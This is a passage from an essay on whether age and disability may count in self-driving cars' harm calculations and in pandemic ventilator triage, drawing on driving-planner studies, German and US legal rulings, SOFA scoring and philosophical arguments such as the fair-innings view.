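Since the harm estimate omits age, the planner would treat the woman of 25 and the man of 80 as equally easy to hurt if they weighed the same. Small differences in position or speed would decide whom the car hit, much like a coin toss. In ordinary driving, the omission puts older people at a disadvantage. Goodall cites research that found a 70-year-old three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. If the planner gives them the same estimated risk, the older person may face about three times the risk of death. Ignoring age therefore still affects how harm is distributed between young and old, but the car's engineers won't notice because the difference never appears in the calculation.

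Adding age to the harm estimate would make the car leave more room for the old man on an ordinary street. But if the car also used that estimate in an emergency, it would steer toward the young woman.

### Planners that separate each person's risk

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a system by trial and error instead of writing a rule for choosing paths. For each encounter, the system separately calculates the risk to the car and to the other road user. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic and tested it on 75 others.

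| Version, at the strictest limit on risk | Average risk to the car | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Considers everyone | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Considers only the car | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ignores these risks | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The results varied a good deal between scenarios, but considering other people did not generally put the car in more danger, though it did slightly at the loosest limit. In one scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The version that considered everyone stayed behind the cyclist, while other versions tried to overtake through a narrow gap.

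*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues for calculating risk only from the car's point of view. Its own planner also estimates how predictable the car is to everyone else. For example, a driver with the car in her blind spot may turn into it, a risk that the car's own sensors might not reveal. In 683 simulated scenarios, a car that took everyone's perspective accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk to itself than a selfish car did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. A car that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put itself in so much danger.

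This method might let a disability affect driving without giving anyone extra weight. A blind pedestrian can't see which way a quiet car is about to turn, so the planner could count the car as less predictable to him and drive more cautiously. But the researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand, and their scenarios, which involved junctions, merging and motorways, didn't include blind pedestrians.

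Neither planner solves the problem of fragility, because Li and Okhrin reuse the harm formula without age and the newer planner bases severity on speeds and directions. Both studies also report mainly on how risk shifts between the car and everyone else. In the example of the children and cyclists, risk shifts from one group outside the car to another, so a single average for "others" could improve while cyclists became less safe.

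### Agreeing before anyone knows their place

Defenders of giving children extra room can use the argument that the German commission illustrated with vaccination, and ask what people would accept before knowing whether they would be the child or the cyclist. Someone equally likely to be either has a 7.5 in a million chance of a collision if the car stays in the middle and a 5.5 in a million chance if it moves over, so she has a reason to prefer the extra room.

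This is a good argument for shifting risk, but it also supports using age in dilemmas. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be the woman of 25 or the man of 80 has a 12.5% chance of dying if a coin toss decides whom the car hits, and a 5% chance if it always hits the younger person. She should prefer that second rule if she only wants to survive. If she wants to lose as few years as possible, she should prefer that the car always hit the older person, because her expected loss is then 1.8 years, compared with 3 if it always hits the younger. Either way, she has a reason to reject the coin toss. Defenders of the two-part position who use this argument to justify the extra room can't ignore what it implies about the dilemma.

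Real people also find it hard to keep such agreements. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. People may sincerely endorse a rule in the abstract and reject it once they know how it would affect them.

Goodall suggests examining who benefits from a risk and who chose it, using questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The cyclists didn't choose the extra room for children and don't gain from it directly, but they may gain from automated cars as a whole if human drivers would have hit 8 of them where automated cars hit 7. This is the best case for the European baseline, because it relies on a benefit cyclists actually receive rather than an agreement they might have made.

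### People who were safe until the car turned

Another reply is that traffic always shifts risk from some people to others, but under the German commission's rule a car must never sacrifice a bystander, such as someone on the pavement.

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, points to a difficulty with this attractive principle. Many people think it right to divert the trolley towards one person to save five. If they also think an automated car should not swerve in an apparently similar case, they have to explain the difference. A defender of the principle could say that pedestrians need to be able to rely on being safe on the pavement, whereas people don't plan their daily lives around the risk of runaway trolleys. That would justify a firm rule against swerving onto pavements, even if more people sometimes died as a result.

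It does less for the cyclists, who are already on the road and face 5 collisions per million passes before the car moves over. If nobody may face any added risk for someone else's benefit, the car could never move away from a child toward a cyclist, or away from a cyclist toward a child. A workable rule can protect only people who were not in danger at all, which excludes almost everyone in traffic.

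The rule also does not cover the case of the woman of 25 and the man of 80. The car threatens both of them from the start, so neither is a bystander.

### When does driving become an emergency?

Someone could also defend the two-part position by drawing the line where German law does, which bans weighting by personal traits only once the car can't avoid endangering human life. Earlier precautions could then depend on traits even if they moved some risk to other people.

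Software can contain such a boundary. When no valid path is left, the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built ignores comfort and travel time and chooses a path based on risk alone. An engineer who had included age in the harm estimate could drop it at the same point. The boundary would depend on technical choices, such as the maximum acceptable risk, but many workable legal limits also depend on such choices.

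Why a trait should stop counting when death is nearly certain is harder to explain. Goodall gives one reason to treat near-certain death differently from a small risk. In 2015, American transport officials valued preventing a statistical death at $9.4 million, but paying that sum doesn't entitle anyone to kill. People also don't consult the figure before trying to rescue trapped miners. Goodall therefore suggests that the value of a life in the calculation should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

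Giving extra weight to likelier deaths, as this suggestion does, strengthens the case for hitting the woman of 25. If, for illustration, each risk is weighted by the square of the probability of death, her 0.1 chance of dying if hit counts as 0.01 and the man's 0.4 chance counts as 0.16. His risk is four times hers but counts sixteen times as much.

A better reason for the boundary is the danger of mistakes. Goodall notes that experts can confidently predict the results of only the most catastrophic crashes. A car that mistakes a man of 50 for one of 80 may slow down unnecessarily on an ordinary street, but in an emergency it may steer at someone because of that error. This danger supports a ban on using age only until sensors can estimate age reliably.

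Rebecca Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, argues that such a boundary would rarely leave the car with a choice. Based on vehicle dynamics, she thinks a self-driving car in these supposed dilemmas should perform its best emergency stop, which requires no information about who is in front of it. If young and old people are equally likely to be in its path, and braking doesn't change the chances of death, the results match those of the coin toss. In practice, hard braking would usually lower both people's chances of dying, which the coin toss does not do. But the car needs working brakes, and where it ends up still depends on whom it was leaving room for a moment earlier.

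### Seconds and injuries

The most useful reply concerns how the extra care affects other people. A car that slows for a child delays its passengers by a few seconds, but a car that moves towards a cyclist may cause her to lose a leg. Unlike the passengers, she can complain that the car injured her to protect somebody else.

Delay still matters. The American officials valued an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30 and preventing a death at $9.4 million, which makes one death equivalent to about 707,000 hours of delay. If slowing down costs one passenger three seconds, it is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least one death in about 850 million passes, even before counting injuries. The total delay would then be about 81 years, as long as many people live. But that delay is spread over hundreds of millions of trips, and no passenger loses more than three seconds on any of them, while the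 two extra cyclists lose far more. People who think that small losses to many cannot add up to one person's death will find slowing down easier to justify than it is on this calculation.

Pu, Xie and Liu (2026), in *VLM-VPI*, tested this kind of precaution in a driving simulator. Their system uses an AI model to judge from a camera image and recorded movements whether a pedestrian is going to wait. If not, the car brakes at a distance that depends on the pedestrian's apparent age. It switches to emergency control at 9.35 metres for an adult, 1.4 times that distance for a child and 1.2 times for an older person. Compared with using the same distances for everyone, this reduced dangerous encounters by 60% for children and 54.5% for older people. The complete system also reduced false alarms from 7.4% to 2.8%. It cut the average time to cross a junction from 13.5 to 11.8 seconds, so better judgement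 about who will wait can recover some of the time lost to extra care.

The controller keeps the steering unchanged while it brakes, so the car doesn't swerve towards a cyclist beside it. Braking can still shift risk to the people behind. At the two strongest levels, 70% and 100% of gravitational acceleration, a driver following closely may not stop in time. Pu and colleagues report on encounters between the car and pedestrians, and their results don't include rear-end collisions. Braking gently from further away reduces this danger, so a trait that the car can recognise early is useful.

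A car can often avoid shifting risk from one person to another as well. If it cannot pass safely between a child and a cyclist, it can wait behind the cyclist until the child is out of reach. This again causes a delay without raising anyone's chance of injury. Waiting is no longer an option once the car must hit either the woman of 25 or the man of 80.

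## How have triage rules drawn the line?

A hospital with one free ventilator and two patients who need it cannot delay choosing between them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, courts, regulators and medical societies had to decide what doctors may consider when they make that choice. Many settled on short-term survival, the chance that a patient survives the current illness if treated.

Age and disability can lower a patient's chance of short-term survival, so a triage rule based on that chance lets them affect who gets the ventilator. They may do so only by changing the estimate of survival, the p in the formula for expected harm, and not w, the weight given to a life. The German Ethics Commission set a stricter rule for cars, which may not distinguish between people by age or physical constitution at all in an unavoidable accident.

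### The German order of December 2021

Germany had no law on triage when the pandemic began, and nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had left them unprotected. The court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) upheld the complaint of eight of them. They had physical impairments and relied on other people's help, and they feared that doctors would treat both as signs of a poor prognosis.

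Most German hospitals looked to recommendations by DIVI, an association for intensive and emergency medicine. Their decisive factor was how likely a patient was to survive the acute illness with intensive care. The court accepted this criterion because it "does not rely on appraising the worth of a human life".

The court rejected long-term survival as a criterion. Suppose two patients each have a 60% chance of surviving pneumonia on the ventilator, but one has a muscle disease and can expect 15 more years while the other can expect 40. They are tied on short-term survival, but a long-term criterion would rank the patient with the muscle disease below the other, and below almost anyone of the same age. The court thought that disabled people would regularly go without treatment under such a rule, including some whose lives doctors wrongly assumed would be short. The rule would also have changed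 the aim from a patient's survival to "maximising human lifespans as such".

The judges cited their own earlier ruling on hijacked planes, which the Ethics Commission had used to argue against offsetting a car's victims against one another. They repeated that human dignity forbids weighing life against life, but held that parliament may still set criteria for allocating scarce treatment. A natural explanation is that a doctor who picks one patient rescues someone threatened by illness, whereas an air force that shoots down a plane kills the people on board.

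The order allows an existing condition to count only if it lowers the chance of surviving the acute illness. The court doubted that doctors would always keep to this limit. Expert bodies had told it that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life, work under severe time pressure and have no specific training on disability. According to the order, Germany's medical association, the Bundesärztekammer (2020), accepted in its statement to the court that triage decisions may involve "subjective elements".

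So the court objected to parliament's failure to legislate, not to the criterion. It told lawmakers to act as soon as possible but let them choose how. They could write criteria into law, require a second doctor's agreement, make hospitals document each decision, or improve training.

### What a frailty scale measures

DIVI's recommendations also treated frailty as a sign of poor prospects and referred to the Clinical Frailty Scale. Geriatricians in Canada developed this scale, which runs from 1 for very fit people to 9 for terminally ill people. In between, the score depends largely on how much help someone needs. A person who depends completely on others for personal care scores at least 7.

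If a woman of 85 could dress herself last year and now can't, that is a sign that her body is failing in several ways at once, and it helps predict whether she will survive intensive care. A man of 30 who has needed help with dressing since a spinal injury ten years ago may get the same score, although his need for help is little evidence about the health of his heart or kidneys.

The Federal Constitutional Court did not object to scales as such, since they make urgent decisions faster and more consistent. But it noted that this one was developed for other purposes and takes no account of disability, so people who need daily assistance might easily be rated frail. Doctors might also associate a high score with a poor quality of life. The score would then affect both the estimate of a patient's survival and the weight given to the patient's life, and nobody could tell from the score which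 had decided the case.

Britain had faced the same problem at the start of the pandemic. On 20 March 2020 NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England, told hospitals to assess adults on the scale on admission, and to question whether intensive care was appropriate for those who scored 5 or more. Disability organisations and families protested, and lawyers threatened to take NICE to court. Five days later NICE changed the guidance. It told doctors not to use the scale for younger people, or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess these patients individually.

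This correction made the estimate more accurate without giving anyone's life extra weight. Researchers had tested the scale mainly on older people, so a score of 7 was not good evidence about the chances of a young man with cerebral palsy. The correction did not protect the 85-year-old, but she arguably didn't need it if her score predicted how she would fare.

### Section 5c of the Infection Protection Act

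The German parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress's legal summary *Germany* (December 2025), the section applied only if an infectious disease was at least partly responsible for the shortage. Doctors could choose between patients only by their current, short-term probability of survival, and had to disregard disability, age and degree of frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Doctors could not take a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another.

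The instruction to disregard age is hard to follow. If an 80-year-old is less likely to survive pneumonia because he is 80, a doctor who estimates his chances honestly has taken his age into account. The section makes sense if it bars doctors from treating age as a reason in its own right but lets them count its effect on the lungs when they estimate survival. On that reading, it draws the line between p and w, as does the narrower reading of the German ban for driverless cars.

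Fourteen doctors challenged the section with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the section void in an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November. The court held that a law on whom doctors must treat restricts their freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. Parliament can pass laws to fight infectious diseases, but the court regarded triage as a way of dealing with the consequences of a pandemic. Two of the eight judges dissented.

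The court never decided whether the criteria themselves were acceptable. Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025) nevertheless welcomed the order as a victory for doctors' freedom. Two of the complainants were emergency and intensive-care doctors from Bremerhaven. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, harshly criticised the court for finding in 2021 that "the legislator" had failed to protect disabled people, then ruling four years later that the same parliament was not the legislator responsible.

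The annulment is retroactive, so section 5c is treated as if it had never existed, but the duty to protect disabled patients that the court declared in 2021 still stands. For now, doctors decide at their own discretion within the limits of proper medical care, according to a law firm's briefing, Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). They no longer risk prosecution for departing from section 5c, and they might risk it if they follow the section mechanically where good medicine requires something else. For disabled patients, this is close to the position before 2021, which the court had found inadequate because general bans on discrimination were too vague to help anyone in an emergency.

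### Sixteen states and a legal opinion

Germany's 16 states make the health law that the federal parliament has no power to make. Two days after the court published its order, the federal and state disability commissioners used *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) to call on the states to agree on uniform rules, arguing that a person's survival must not depend on where they live. In its reply to a parliamentary question, Wahlen's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), the Berlin government also said it wanted the same rules in every state, but it could not yet say what they would contain or when they would be ready.

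The states' health ministers took up the matter in Hanover on 10 and 11 June 2026, four and a half years after the court had asked for action as soon as possible. The minutes of the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz (2026) record that they agreed, with no votes against, that a law must protect disabled people from discrimination in such decisions and give doctors legal certainty. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can make the rules themselves or whether a federal law is needed after all, and asked for a proposed wording.

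### Alabama, Pennsylvania and Tennessee

American regulators moved faster because they already had a law to enforce. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. The civil-rights office of the federal health department (HHS) enforces it.

Alabama adopted criteria for rationing ventilators in 2010. Bloomberg Law's *Alabama Takes Down Allegedly Discriminatory Ventilator Guidance* (2020) reports that they allegedly let hospitals refuse ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". In March 2020 a disability organisation complained to the civil-rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). On 28 March the office reminded hospitals that civil-rights law still applied in a pandemic, and on 8 April it announced a settlement.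 According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state agreed to say publicly that the criteria were no longer in force, remove every link to them and leave similar provisions out of future plans. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program* adds that Alabama later issued new guidelines with protections against discrimination.

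HHS (2020) was concerned that a hospital might deny or stop treatment "simply because an individual has an intellectual disability". An intellectual disability does not in itself prevent a ventilator from helping a patient, so a blanket exclusion like this can only rest on a false belief about survival or a low opinion of the life the ventilator would save.

Pennsylvania's guidelines did not exclude anyone outright, but according to the complaint described in HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020), they gave patients with certain listed impairments lower priority without an individual assessment. The state revised them in April 2020. Tennessee also updated its plan, and HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) counted this as the office's fourth resolution with a state over disability discrimination during the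 pandemic. One of the four, with Connecticut, concerned support persons for disabled patients in hospital rather than rationing. All four were settlements, so no judge ruled on the limits of the law.

The American office restricted the use of age less than the German parliament did. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021), the office's guidance let doctors consider age as one clinical factor in assessing an individual patient. The office had also warned hospitals not to give older people the lowest priority.

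HHS wrote the principles on disability into a regulation, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024). Blumberg explains in *The 504 Regulations Now Explicitly Prohibit Healthcare Discrimination Based on Disability* that section 84.56 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars health providers that take federal money from discriminating against patients on the basis of disability. They may not deny or limit treatment on several listed grounds, including stereotypes, the idea that a disabled patient will burden others, and the belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. The rule applies to life-sustaining care and to crisis standards, the plans hospitals follow when resources run short, according to Disability Scoop's *Feds Bar Disability Discrimination In Health Care* (2024). A neighbouring section restricts measures that discount the value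 of extending a disabled person's life, as some uses of quality-adjusted life years do.

AAHD (2024), in a memorandum for two coalitions of disability organisations, says HHS had collected extensive evidence of discrimination in transplants, life-sustaining treatment and triage plans. In a letter to providers, HHS cited research in which large proportions of practising doctors believed that disabled people had a lower quality of life because of their disabilities.

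Section 84.56 bans certain reasons for refusing treatment, but a doctor may still withhold treatment that is clinically inappropriate for a particular patient. It does not specify who should get a ventilator when there are too few.

The regulation took effect in July 2024. That September, Texas and 16 other states sued to overturn it, though they objected mainly to other parts, such as its treatment of gender dysphoria. Overturning the regulation would remove section 84.56 but not all of the protection behind it. HHS obtained the 2020 settlements before that section existed, relying on Section 504, the older regulation under it, and other civil-rights laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act.

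### A patient who does not speak

Many triage plans estimate short-term survival with the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. Each gets between 0 and 4 points, and a higher total means a sicker patient. The points for the brain come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up three responses:

- opening the eyes, from 1 to 4
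- speaking, from 1 to 5
- moving, from 1 to 6

A fully alert person scores 15. Someone who opens her eyes, makes no sound, and moves normally scores 4 + 1 + 6 = 11, and SOFA gives 2 points for a score of 10 to 12.

Imagine a woman with cerebral palsy who has never spoken and writes on a tablet. She arrives with pneumonia and scores 4 points for her lungs and kidneys. She is wide awake and answers the doctor's questions on her tablet. If the doctor fills in the form as printed, she gets 2 more points for not speaking, for a total of 6.

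How that affects her depends on the hospital's policy. For example, the model policy that the University of Pittsburgh circulated in 2020 and New York State's 2015 guidelines treat her differently.

| Policy | With a score of 4 | With a score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, SOFA part only | 1 priority point (best) | 2 priority points |
| Pittsburgh, with 2 further points for a life-limiting condition | 3 points, highest priority group | 4 points, middle priority group |
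| New York | Highest priority for a ventilator (up to 7) | Highest priority for a ventilator (up to 7) |

In New York the error makes no difference to her, although it would to a patient whose score rose from 6 to 8. At a Pittsburgh-style hospital that ranks patients by their exact number of points, it puts her behind everyone who has only one point. If the hospital sorts patients into three broad groups, she stays in the top group unless she also has points for a condition that limits her life expectancy. Those points are for long-term survival, which the German court rejected as a criterion.

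The doctor can correct this by scoring her speech against what is normal for her. The scale includes speech because a patient who suddenly stops talking may be losing consciousness, and patients who lose consciousness die more often, but her silence is not a sign of this. Removing the 2 points makes the estimate of her survival more accurate without giving her life more weight than anyone else's. American law calls this a reasonable modification, the equivalent of a reasonable accommodation in the UN convention. In its 2022 guidance, HHS used the Glasgow scale as an example of a tool that may need one.

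The same remedy is harder to apply to a man whose kidneys failed years ago and who lives on dialysis. SOFA can give him the full 4 points for his kidneys on an ordinary day. These points also come from a lasting condition, but long-term kidney failure may make pneumonia more dangerous, so deducting all 4 could make his prognosis look better than it is. A hospital that wants an accurate estimate should deduct only as much as the evidence on dialysis patients supports. If it deducts more, it is compensating him for his disability rather than correcting a measurement. That policy may be defensible, but it needs a different argument.

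### Age limits in Italy and age as a predictor

Italy's intensive-care doctors faced these choices before most of Europe. On 6 March 2020 their professional society, SIAARTI, issued recommendations for hospitals running out of beds. The society said that hospitals might have to set an age limit for admission to intensive care, to keep beds for patients with a better chance of survival and more years to live.

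This combined two arguments that the German court later separated. If age is only a quick estimate of who will survive, an age limit is a crude form of the short-term criterion, and it can wrongly exclude a fit 82-year-old who is more likely to survive than a sick man of 60. If the limit is meant to save more years of life, it ranks patients by how long they have left, and it would still do so if survival were estimated more accurately. In January 2021, SIAARTI and Italy's society of legal medicine published revised guidance that dropped fixed cut-offs and treated age as one part of an overall assessment.

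Excluding age from the estimate altogether has a drawback too, because age helps predict who will die. In *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score*, Raschke and colleagues (2021) studied American patients on ventilators with COVID-19 pneumonia. In a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the one who died would have had the higher SOFA score about 59% of the time and been the older about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

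A hospital that must triage by short-term survival but may not consider age would therefore have to ignore a better predictor than the score it was using. Both this hospital and one that considers age can truthfully say they count every life equally, although the second will turn away older patients more often.

### Is short-term survival neutral?

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule names no protected trait but puts people with that trait at an unjustified disadvantage. Germany's Constitutional Court noted in 2021 that the constitution forbids it in the case of disability. The court accepted short-term survival as a triage criterion because it does not appraise the worth of a life. This answers the charge of ranking lives, but a rule can discriminate indirectly without appraising anyone's worth. For example, an employer who requires every clerk to climb a ladder may exclude wheelchair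 users without good reason.

*Wir brauchen Regeln für den Schutz von Menschen mit Behinderung* (2025), a statement in plain German by the disability commissioners, criticizes the common view that whoever is most likely to survive should get help first, because this can leave disabled people with no help.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of patients and only one ventilator for each pair. In each pair, one patient has a 70% chance of surviving on the ventilator, and the other, who has weak lungs from a lifelong disability, has a 50% chance. Whoever doesn't get the ventilator dies.

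| Rule | Non-disabled survivors | Disabled survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chance always wins | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Lottery weighted by chance of survival | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| Coin toss | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Equal numbers of survivors | 29 | 29 | 58 |

Defenders of the short-term criterion can argue that it saves 10 more people than the coin toss, as the last column shows, and that each of those 10 matters as much as anyone else. The criterion ignores disabilities that don't affect survival, so the patient who has used a wheelchair since a spinal injury has the same claim as anyone else with the same odds. Defenders can also argue that a disadvantage is discrimination only if nothing justifies it, and that saving lives is about as strong a justification as there could be.

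Critics point to the middle column, where the disabled patients had an even chance of surviving with treatment but none of them was treated. A woman born with weak lungs already knows that she stands to lose by such a rule, so the Ethics Commission's argument about vaccination, that nobody knows beforehand who will lose, does not apply. Inadequate care may also have made her lungs worse. The 2024 American rule calls for accessible examination tables because many clinics lacked them, and a patient whom doctors could never examine properly may arrive in intensive care with damage that earlier treatment would have prevented and that now lowers her priority under the criterion.

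It's hard to say what should replace the criterion, though. If a hospital ignored every reduction in the chance of survival that comes from a disability, it would also have to ignore severe heart failure and emphysema, because the German court counts a chronic illness as a disability if it limits a person's life considerably and for a long time. The doctor would be left with the severity of the acute illness, which on its own predicts survival less well.

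Preferring the patient with the better chance of survival can be well justified when the two patients' chances are far apart, but hard to defend when they are close. If the chances were 51% and 49%, this rule would save one more person in 100 pairs than a coin toss, and no disabled patient would get a ventilator. No doctor can estimate survival that precisely, least of all with a score that reached 0.59 in the American study. With chances of 90% and 5%, the rule would save 90 people in 100 pairs, while a coin toss would save about 47. This suggests that a hospital should use the rule only when the difference in chances is larger than the possible error in its estimates.

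The criterion can also fail to save the most lives, because it ranks patients by how likely they are to survive with the ventilator, not by how much the ventilator improves their chances. Suppose a non-disabled man has a 70% chance of surviving with the ventilator and a 30% chance without it, while a disabled woman has a 60% chance with it and a 5% chance without it. Under the criterion, the man gets the ventilator. In 100 such pairs, about 75 people would survive if the hospital treated the man (70 men and 5 women), and about 90 if it treated the woman (60 women and 30 men). When patients have some chance of surviving without treatment, the criterion can therefore disadvantage disabled people and also lead to more deaths, in which case it can't be justified as a way to save lives.

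### Lotteries and queues

Some philosophers would toss the coin whatever the odds. In his 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek imagined a drug supply that could save either one person or five others, and argued for giving everyone an equal chance. He reasoned that each person stands to lose his own life, and nobody suffers the loss of five. If he is right, the 10 extra survivors in the example are no reason to deny the disabled patients a chance. Most people find that hard to accept when the numbers grow.

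A more common proposal is to hold a lottery only among patients whose chances are similar. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) recommended this over first come, first served.

The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of German disability organisations, wants to go further. Its April 2026 *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* accepts short-term survival as a test of whether a patient can benefit from intensive care. But it says hospitals must not compare the chances of patients who pass that test, because doing so carries a particular danger of discrimination. The alliance also rules out frailty scales, life expectancy, age and any judgement about quality of life. It wants hospitals to appoint trained representatives to protect disabled patients'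 interests in each decision.

The number of lives lost under this proposal depends on how demanding the test is. If a 5% chance is enough to pass, the hospital must treat that patient's claim as equal to the claim of someone with a 90% chance. If patients need at least a 40% chance, far fewer lives are lost, but a patient at 39% gets nothing, and many of the patients just below the threshold will be people with disabilities. The paper doesn't specify a threshold or a way to choose among those who pass, which leaves a lottery or the order of arrival.

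Treating patients in order of arrival spares doctors from comparing them, but it is less neutral than a lottery. A man who lives near the hospital and can drive there arrives before a woman who has to wait for an ambulance that can take her wheelchair. In 2020, SIAARTI objected to first come, first served because, once the beds are full, it amounts to deciding to refuse everyone who falls ill later, however good their chances.

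Section 5c introduced much of this indirectly. Norbert Paulo, who also criticized the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (2024) that the ban on withdrawing treatment made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. Doctors can compare two patients only if both need the same free ventilator at the same time. If three patients a day arrive at random and each can wait two hours, the chance that another arrives while the first is waiting is about 22%. In most cases the ventilator goes to the only candidate, and doctors may not reassign it afterwards.

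If hospitals could withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another, they would save more people. A patient whose chance of survival had dropped to 20% after a week on a ventilator would have to give it up to a newcomer with a 70% chance. The Deutscher Behindertenrat insists on keeping the ban on such withdrawals wherever the treatment still makes medical sense. Without the ban, a disabled patient with middling chances would have to fear every new arrival, and people who use a ventilator at home might stay away from hospital in case someone took it. There is also a moral difference between withholding a ventilator and withdrawing one, because a patient who doesn't get one dies of pneumonia, while a patient already on one is being kept alive until a doctor decides to switch it off.

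## Should age or remaining years of life count after all?

A lottery gives a patient of 20 and a patient of 80 the same chance of getting the last ventilator. Many people think that is unfair, because the older patient has already had sixty years that the younger one may never get. A lottery can also seem wasteful if the winner lives for four months and the loser would have lived for forty years. These two objections can support treating different patients, because the first is about how long each has lived and the second is about how long each has left. The German court rejected life expectancy as a triage criterion, but several philosophers and economists think age, remaining years or both should count.

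### Seventy years as a fair share

In *The Value of Life*, the British philosopher Harris (1985) imagined a friendless 70-year-old widower and a 40-year-old mother of three who both need the only place on a dialysis programme. He began with the case for ignoring their ages, which is that neither knows how long they have left, each may want that time as much as the other does, and whoever misses out loses all of it. Harris also described a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55, and thought it would be invidious for the rescuers to shout "youngest first!"

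Yet he felt that someone who has had a long and happy life has less to complain about than someone who hasn't. The fair-innings argument, which takes its name from a batsman's turn at cricket, tries to make sense of this feeling:

1. Some span of years, say 70, is a reasonable share of life.
2. Anyone who wants to go on living suffers an injustice if others let them die when they could have saved them, whatever their age.
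3. Someone who dies before 70 also misses out on a fair share, which an older person has already had.
4. When rescuers can save only one person, they should prevent the greater injustice.
5. They should therefore save someone who has not had a fair innings before someone who has, and otherwise give everyone an equal chance.

Any particular number in the first step is hard to defend. A woman of 30 competing with a man of 40 can say that he has had ten more years than she has, and that 40 seems to her a reasonable age to reach. A 20-year-old could say the same to her. If both are right, the argument becomes a rule of always saving the youngest.

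Harris considered a reply that compares living a full life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes, a runner given four has no more realistic a chance of finishing than one given three. Similarly, if a full life takes 70 years, people who die at 30 and at 40 have both missed it. He accepted this only in part, because people also value the years they do live. His own solution was to leave the age categories vague. Rescuers may save the younger patient if no reasonable person would doubt that one is nearing old age and the other is not. In doubtful cases, they should choose at random. Under this rule, a car that would certainly kill either a woman of 25 or a man of 80 should spare the woman, but it should choose at random between people of 30 and 40.

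Remaining years play no part in this argument. A woman of 30 who would live for two more years comes before a man of 75 who would live for ten. The argument also doesn't always favour the younger person. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* suggests that priority depends on the age at which someone would die without help. Suppose a drug can add five years to one life. One candidate is 50 and would otherwise die at 75, and the other is 60 and would otherwise die at 61. The argument favours the 60-year-old, who is about to die short of a fair innings.

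The economist Alan Williams replaced the sharp threshold with weights. In *Intergenerational Equity*, Williams (1997) described the feeling that anyone who lives past the normal span is "living on borrowed time". He proposed that a year of life should count for more if it goes to someone who would otherwise fall short of that span. A health service that prefers five years for a 40-year-old to six years for a 70-year-old, for example, has to value each of the younger patient's years at more than 1.2 times each of the older patient's. *One and done?* quotes Williams, who counted himself among those who would lose out, as saying that the idea "calls for self-restraint by us elderly".

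Few hospitals have adopted age as a criterion. According to *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, the intensive-care society of Australia and New Zealand gave priority to younger patients when clinical priority was similar, and Pakistan's bioethics committee set out five age bands. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the criterion, which the ministry thought violated equal human dignity.

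### The complete lives system

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, thought no single principle was enough. They would favor the young, patients with a good prognosis, and choices that save more lives, and would hold a lottery between patients with roughly equal claims. In a public-health emergency, they would also give priority to people who can help save others, such as workers who make vaccines. They called this combination the complete lives system because its goal is for as many people as possible to live a whole life.

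The system gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40, and lower priority to anyone younger or older. Persad and colleagues think the death of a woman of 20 is worse than that of a two-month-old girl, because the woman has formed plans that need a long life, and her parents and teachers have put years of effort into her. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, recalls a similar idea from Peter Singer, who compared life to a Himalayan expedition. In Singer's comparison, abandoning the climb just below the summit is worse than abandoning it when it was only a whim, or on the way home.

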